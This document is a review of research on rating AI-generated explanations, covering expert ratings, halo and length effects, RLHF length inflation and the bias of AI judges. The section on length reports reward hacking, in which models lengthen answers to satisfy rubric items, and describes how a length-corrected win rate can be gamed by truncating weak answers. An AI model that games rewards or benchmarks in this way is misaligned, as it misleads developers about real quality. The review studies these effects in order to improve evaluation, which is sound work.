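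Accuracy and completeness ratings mean more when the raters know the subject. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) recruited raters with a master's degree or doctorate in medicine or healthcare. The raters assessed explanations of 30 five-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 each wrote an explanation for every question after the researchers gave them the correct answer. Three people rated each explanation, apparently on a five-point scale.

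| Average score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.35 | 2.67 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 4.61 | 4.53 |

The models were almost equal on correctness and relevance, but GPT-4's explanations were clearly more complete. Completeness accounted for almost 80% of the difference between the models' averages across the three scores, 4.14 and 3.85, which on their own would suggest a modest general advantage.

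The strict definition of completeness required an explanation to justify "sufficiently and convincingly" why each of the five options was right or wrong. Covering each option is a clear requirement, because raters could check whether the explanation had skipped any. The word "convincingly" is less helpful, because it adds persuasiveness to a question about content.

Automatic measures could not replace these ratings. The researchers calculated 11 scores for GPT-4's explanations, several of them by comparing the explanations with ones written by human experts. All 11 scores correlated negatively with the raters' completeness scores, from −0.04 to −0.37. With only 30 explanations, most of these correlations could easily be due to chance, but none of the scores shows promise as a measure of completeness.

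### Ranking explanations by coverage

Researchers can also measure completeness by having people rank several explanations of the same verdict. Omissions are easier to notice this way, because a point missing from one explanation may appear in another. But a ranking doesn't show whether any explanation is good enough, since the best of three poor ones still comes first.

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) tests CLUE, a method for explaining why a fact-checking model is more or less certain of its verdict. CLUE finds passages in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict, and has the model base its explanation on them. For each of ten claims, twelve people ranked three explanations, two from versions of CLUE and one from a simpler prompt.

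Participants ranked the explanations on helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy, consistency and overall quality. Coverage meant that an explanation did "not miss any important points that contribute to the fact check". Non-redundancy meant that it contained nothing repeated or irrelevant, so one rating covered two separate faults. Participants could see two evidence documents for each claim, so they could judge coverage without already knowing the subject.

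The researchers report that people ranked CLUE's explanations first about twice as often as those from the simpler prompt. But two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so if people ranked at random, a CLUE explanation would still come first 67% of the time, twice as often as the other.

| Criterion | CLUE ranked first |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 68% |
| Consistency | 72% |
| Coverage | 72% |
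| Helpfulness | 73% |
| Non-redundancy | 76% |

With 120 rankings for each criterion, chance alone could easily produce a share of up to about 75%. Only the non-redundancy result is higher, and only slightly. A single overall ranking would have hidden even this possible advantage, because CLUE's share for overall quality was almost exactly what chance would produce.

Participants also agreed very little. The researchers measured agreement separately for each criterion in four sets of claims, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sixteen of the 20 results were below 0.1.

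The study also measured coverage automatically, as the share of the selected pairs of passages that an explanation mentioned. On health claims, one version of CLUE scored higher than the other on this measure (44% against 33%), but people ranked it slightly worse for coverage on average. The automatic measure reflects whether an explanation includes what affected the model's certainty, while people judged whether it included what mattered for checking the claim.

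The average result can be reliable even when agreement between individuals is low. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated a study by Atanasova and colleagues that used nearly the same definition of coverage. For each of 40 claims, three doctoral students ranked three explanations, one from professional fact-checkers and two from AI models.

| Source of the explanation | Average rank, original study | Average rank, repeat |
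|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| Model trained to explain and predict verdicts together | 1.69 | 1.83 |
| Model trained only to explain | 1.88 | 2.03 |

Agreement was low in both studies (alpha was 0.27 in the original and 0.35 in the repeat), but the order of the systems was the same. The two groups' average ranks for individual explanations correlated at about 0.5. A small panel may therefore be able to show which system usually gives better coverage, but it is less reliable for judging individual explanations.

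### When agreement with a verdict lifts every score

A halo effect can occur even when readers rate an explanation's clarity, relevance, accuracy and completeness separately, because their impression of one quality influences their ratings of the others. A reader who agrees with a verdict may rate its explanation higher on all four than a reader who disagrees.

Some of this influence is reasonable. A reader who knows that a verdict is wrong has good reason to suspect that its explanation contains an error or leaves something out. But a wrong conclusion doesn't make a sentence harder to understand, so clarity ratings can reveal a halo effect. If people who disagree with a verdict rate its explanation as less clear than people who agree with it do, their opinion of the verdict has probably affected their rating.

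The language model that rated CRAVE's explanations gave lower clarity scores when the verdict was wrong. This could be a halo effect, or the explanations may have been less clear, since confusing evidence can cause both a wrong verdict and a muddled explanation. People gave similar clarity scores whether the verdict was right or wrong, but this doesn't rule out a halo effect, because they may not have known which verdicts were wrong. The researchers didn't report whether these raters agreed with the verdicts.

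During early tests, Wiegreffe and colleagues themselves found it hard to rate an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. They therefore showed raters only correct answers, told them to treat each answer as correct even if they disagreed, and hid the other options. This reduces the influence of disagreement, but it means the study can't show how people rate explanations of wrong answers. The medical study has the same limitation because the models explained only correct answers.

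The same design shows that good ratings don't mean an explanation describes the model's reasoning. When GPT-3 answered the everyday questions itself, it was right about half the time. Its explanations of the correct answers were equally acceptable on average whether or not it had chosen those answers.

Good writing can also produce a halo effect. Brassard and colleagues observed that well-written explanations usually score highly on everything else, so they had GPT-3.5 improve the fluency of 500 explanations without giving it any other information. The table compares the average ratings of each original collection with those of the explanations rewritten from a subset of it.

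| | CoS-E, original | CoS-E, rewritten | COPA-SSE, original | COPA-SSE, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Factual (−1 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| New information (0 to 3) | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Overall (1 to 5) | 1.89 | 2.06 | 2.38 | 2.81 |

The ratings for writing roughly doubled, but those for new information hardly changed, which suggests that raters could tell style from content. Factual ratings also rose, which could reflect either a halo effect or the rating scale. The scale counted "not applicable" as −1 and "not factual" as 0, so if rewriting turned a garbled phrase into a statement that people could judge, its score would rise even without a halo effect.

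The rating task can change people's opinions. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review a system that identified objects in images. Those who corrected the outlines it drew around objects considered the system less accurate than did those who only said whether its labels were right. The researchers found no such effect when people adjusted lists of the words most relevant to a text's topic, where the right answer is partly a matter of opinion. They measured opinions of the system, not of explanations, but searching an explanation for errors in detail might also make raters judge its accuracy more harshly than giving it a quick overall score would.

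Averaging several criteria doesn't remove a halo effect. Unrelated mistakes on four criteria partly cancel out, but if agreeing with the verdict adds half a point to all four scores, it also adds half a point to the average. Having different people rate each criterion would stop one person's impression of the writing from affecting their rating of accuracy. But if most raters agree with the verdict, their agreement would still affect the scores, so a study also needs to record each rater's opinion of the verdict. Park and colleagues recorded these opinions in their study of moral reasoning, but they asked about errors and trust rather than clarity or completeness.

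## How length affects ratings, and whether ratings predict usefulness

Length can also raise an explanation's ratings. This matters beyond individual studies because developers use people's judgements of answers to train language models, so if raters favour longer text, the models learn to write it.

### From a slight preference to longer answers

Training of this kind, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually works like this:

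1. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to predict those choices.
3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of answer that scored well.
4. An AI judge compares the new model's answers with another model's. If the judge also favours length, the longer answers look like progress, and developers have no reason to shorten them.

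A slight preference among the raters can have a large effect on the model. A common kind of reward model calculates the probability that people choose answer A over answer B from the two scores, *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>*:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model can reproduce this by scoring the longer answer about 0.4 higher. A language model that maximizes its score would then write the longer answer every time, even though people choose the shorter one 40% of the time.

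*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarizes classic work from a few years ago in which Singhal and colleagues trained chatbots with a reward that depended only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had made over models trained only to imitate example answers.

Newer models still become wordier under standard training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method raised the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a set of test questions. When the reward took length into account, the average barely changed, at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on the same test still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

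Raters' preferences can't explain all of the growth in response length. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, reports that responses lengthened quickly during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning trace, which wasn't part of the reward model's input. In response, the developers added a bonus for responses that were shorter than others to the same prompt.

Rewarding completeness can have a similar effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with checklists instead of overall preferences. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as the model satisfied more of the items that gave credit for including something. Items that gave credit for avoiding something had almost no relationship with length. These are correlations, but a plausible explanation is that a model without access to the checklist can score higher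 by mentioning everything, which also creates more chances for error.

### The length-controlled win rate

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length by estimating how a comparison would have turned out if both answers had been equally long. It applies this correction to AlpacaEval, a test in which a model answers 805 instructions and an AI judge compares each answer with a baseline model's. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

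The original win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, scored 50.0% against itself. Telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised the score to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the score to 22.9%.

The correction starts with a regression, a formula fitted to the judge's past choices. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$P(\text{win})=\mathrm{logistic}\Bigl(\theta+\phi\,\tanh\frac{d}{s}+\psi\gamma_x\Bigr)$$

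The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The formula adds up three influences on the judge:

- θ is how good the tested model is compared with the baseline.
- φ tanh(*d*/*s*) is the effect of length. *d* is how much longer the tested model's answer is, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the result. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each further increase in length matters less.
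- ψγ<sub>*x*</sub> allows for the difficulty of instruction *x*, which may affect the two models differently.

To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions.

Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 1, difficulty has no effect, and every answer from the tested model is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, so the sum is 0.36 and the predicted win rate is 59%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the predicted win rate is 40%, so the tested model seemed better than the baseline only because its answers were longer.

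The regression can estimate φ because a model's answers vary in length. If the model wins mostly when its answers are unusually long, the formula attributes those wins to length. But the model may also write more when it knows more, in which case the correction removes credit for knowledge. Similarly, if longer explanations of verdicts won because they included a step that readers needed, the correction would remove credit for including that step.

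The correction narrowed the range for the GPT-4 baseline from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07). Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. These people may favour longer answers too, so agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't prove that a ranking is free of length bias.

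The corrected score can still be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's weaker answers down to a few characters, so the regression attributed its failures to short length. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ limited it to 12.2%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length requested.

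### Current judges and longer answers

The AI judge in those experiments is now several generations old, and newer judges treat padding differently. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave AI judges 500 pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions. One answer in each pair was clearer than the other, and the researchers then padded one of the two. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to reward the padding, but five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, tended to punish it.

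When the padding was in the clearer answer, all five newer judges changed a substantial share of their verdicts, although they were instructed to ignore length. Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias, but it may be partly justified, since padding can make a clear answer less clear. They warn that their results may not apply when a judge rates how helpful an explanation is to a lay reader.

Yet other judges from the same year gave longer answers much better rankings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers adjusted for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position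 in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was as large as 3 places.

The two results are compatible if current judges dislike filler but like additional content. The medical answers were not padded copies of each other, so the longer ones probably covered more. Completeness was also one of the judges' five criteria. The physicians had not finished checking the answers, so it is unknown whether the longer ones deserved their higher ranks. Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions, so extra content can't fully explain every judge's preference for longer answers.

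*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested padding and missing content separately with five slightly older models. In 50 pairs, both answers had the same content, but one was about 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models chose the longer answer more often, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter one by only six pairs. But when the shorter answer omitted some of the content, all five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

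Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's experiment. Four of the five judges strongly preferred headings and bullet points to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human raters. Long explanations often have more formatting, so researchers who don't control for formatting may attribute its effect to length.

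Results for the same judge can also conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on a set of chatbot conversations and found almost no length bias in any of them. GPT-4o mini had the highest bias score, at only 0.010. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, GPT-4o mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did. Across the judges in that study, when people considered two responses equally good and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. The share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Low length bias on one test is therefore weak evidence that a judge will ignore length on another.

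### Expert readers and longer documents

People also favour longer text, sometimes only a little less than AI judges do. For spoken conversations, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of 12.9% for people and 17.3% for AI judges.

Expertise doesn't remove the preference for longer text. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but that document was usually longer too. To test the effect of length, the researchers rewrote the weaker documents to reverse which one in each pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs.

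Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the original preference beyond chance was associated with length. Their calculation assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, so a share above half implies that the lawyers tended to prefer the weaker document when it was longer. That is not necessarily a mistake, because the instructions for the better documents asked for completeness, nuance and depth, which take space, and the researchers caution that length and quality may be inseparable in legal work.

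### When people prefer less

People don't always prefer longer explanations. In the experiments with aliens and lists of rules, longer lists received lower ratings, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) found that a full explanation can be worse than none in some respects. A BDI agent is a program that chooses actions using beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent fetching coffee uses its own staff card to enter the kitchen. A full explanation lists six factors, including that a colleague was out of her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the agent took its own card instead of borrowing one. That needs only two factors: it had a card, and it preferred using its own.

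The experiment involved a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. For three situations with each system, participants read a full explanation, a contrastive one or no explanation. After Winikoff excluded people who had failed attention checks or given inconsistent answers about trust, 104 participants remained.

On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, 3.33 and 3.5 with none, and 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. (The paper is inconsistent about which system scored 3.0 and which 3.17.) The difference between contrastive and full explanations was statistically significant for both systems. The difference between full explanations and none was not, although Winikoff's discussion treats it as a real drop in trust. In two of the six situations, however, people given full explanations were significantly less likely than people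 given none to believe that the system had done the right thing.

At the end, everyone compared full and contrastive explanations of the same six situations. They preferred the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. They preferred the full version in the same two situations where it had made people less sure that the system was right. Preference was therefore a poor guide to an explanation's effect, although the people stating a preference had seen both versions and most of those affected had seen only one.

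Length may not be the only reason for these results. In one situation where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive version explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it, but omitted that the pancake was ready to flip. Readers who wondered about the timing needed that fact. The experiment also had no situation where distrust was clearly the right response, so it can't show which explanation would help people notice a mistake.

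Outside such experiments, people often rate complex explanations as better. *Evaluating Everyday Explanations* (Zemla et al., 2017) used answers from websites such as the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. People preferred explanations that gave more causes for an event, and simplicity did not predict higher ratings. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

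This differs from Lombrozo's finding that people preferred a single disease as the explanation for a patient's symptoms. Her participants chose between rival explanations that already accounted for the symptoms, so another disease added nothing they needed. In a Reddit answer, another cause may fill a gap in the explanation. The coffee agent's additional factors were true but did not help answer the narrower question. In all these cases, readers may be responding to whether the added material answers their question rather than to length itself.

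### Ratings compared with performance

If ratings predicted usefulness, people would do better with the explanations they rated highly. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, using programs that had learned to play the video game Ms. Pacman. They trained each program to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. The 100 participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation and chose which goal the program was pursuing.

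Participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, and rated each kind from 1 to 5 after using it. Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
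| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced its action | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The video received the highest ratings and led to the most correct answers, but the ratings were misleading about the other three. People rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly for understanding as the video, although their answers with it were little better than guessing. The explanation of expected rewards came second for accuracy but last on all three ratings.

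That second place was largely due to one of the four goals, losing a life. Only the program with that goal had negative expected rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs, and they did about half the time. Their accuracy on the other three goals was close to chance. An explanation that is hard to read can apparently still contain a clue that answers one particular question.

Participants also stated their confidence in each answer. Of the answers they were very confident about, 60.3% were correct with the video, but only 20.8% with the sentence about the next action. Confidence was informative when the explanation contained useful evidence, but people didn't seem to realize when it contained very little.

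The same mismatch appeared in two other studies. In Lim and colleagues' study of written reasoning, the favourite format was one of the worst for locating errors. In Cohen and colleagues' study of visual puzzles, explanations made students more confident but no more accurate. Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify a program's goal, which is a different task from deciding whether to accept a verdict. But they had asked how well each explanation helped people understand the goal, which is very close to what they tested, and the answers were still unreliable.

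### Automatic measures of explanation quality

Researchers sometimes replace ratings with measures that software can calculate. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such measures with ratings from 167 people. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the verdict. For example, a model would have classified a mushroom as edible if the mushroom had not smelled fishy. The study's 85 explanations covered mushrooms, obesity and heart disease.

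One of the seven measures was completeness, the share of the combined importance of the model's five most influential features that belongs to the features the explanation changes. If those five features have weights of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the explanation changes the first and third, its completeness is 5 out of 10, or 50%. As in the music recommender study, completeness here means how much the explanation covers of the model, not of what a reader needs.

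Participants rated whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, satisfying and sufficiently detailed. Across all 85 explanations, only one measure correlated significantly with the average of the five ratings, and the correlation was modest (0.31). That measure compares the altered example's closeness to real examples of the predicted class with its closeness to real examples of other classes.

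The results also varied by subject. For mushrooms, several measures of how much the explanation changed correlated negatively with the ratings for detail and satisfaction. For obesity, most of the correlations were positive, and for heart disease, none was significant. The researchers conclude that people preferred smaller changes for mushrooms. But on the scale they describe, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no". Unless they reversed the scores before calculating the correlations, the results for mushrooms show the opposite, that people found explanations with more changes more detailed and more satisfying.

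Combining the measures didn't improve predictions much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with several statistical models, and most predictions were worse than guessing the average rating. With only 25 to 30 explanations for each subject, they could reliably detect only strong relationships, so weaker ones may exist.

The five ratings also overlapped heavily, with a single underlying factor accounting for 74.1% of their variation. People who found an explanation satisfying also tended to say it had enough detail, so the detail rating adds little information about completeness beyond the satisfaction rating. The study didn't have people use the explanations in a task, so we can't tell from it whether the ratings or the automatic measures would have predicted usefulness better.

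### Which ratings can replace a test

Ratings are most dependable when they concern readers' own experience, such as whether they like a format. Ratings of effort can also substitute, at least roughly, for measured reading time, since the two agreed in the smartwatch experiment.

If readers agree that an explanation is irrelevant to the verdict, there is little need to test whether it helps them check the verdict. A high relevance rating doesn't replace that test, because it only means that the explanation is on topic.

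Expert ratings of accuracy and completeness can replace a check of the text if the experts have the facts and a list of what the explanation should cover. These ratings are not a substitute for testing the explanation with ordinary readers, who may miss what an expert finds. Ordinary readers' own ratings of accuracy and completeness can't replace the check or the test.

Ratings of helpfulness, understanding, trust and satisfaction can't show whether an explanation helps people catch wrong verdicts. Testing that requires recording which verdicts people accept with and without the explanation. The test can also include people's confidence in each verdict, to measure calibration and discrimination.

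Designers can't safely use ratings even to shortlist explanations for testing. Dropping the lowest-rated of the four Ms. Pacman explanations would have removed the second most accurate one and kept two that were no better, or barely better, than guessing.
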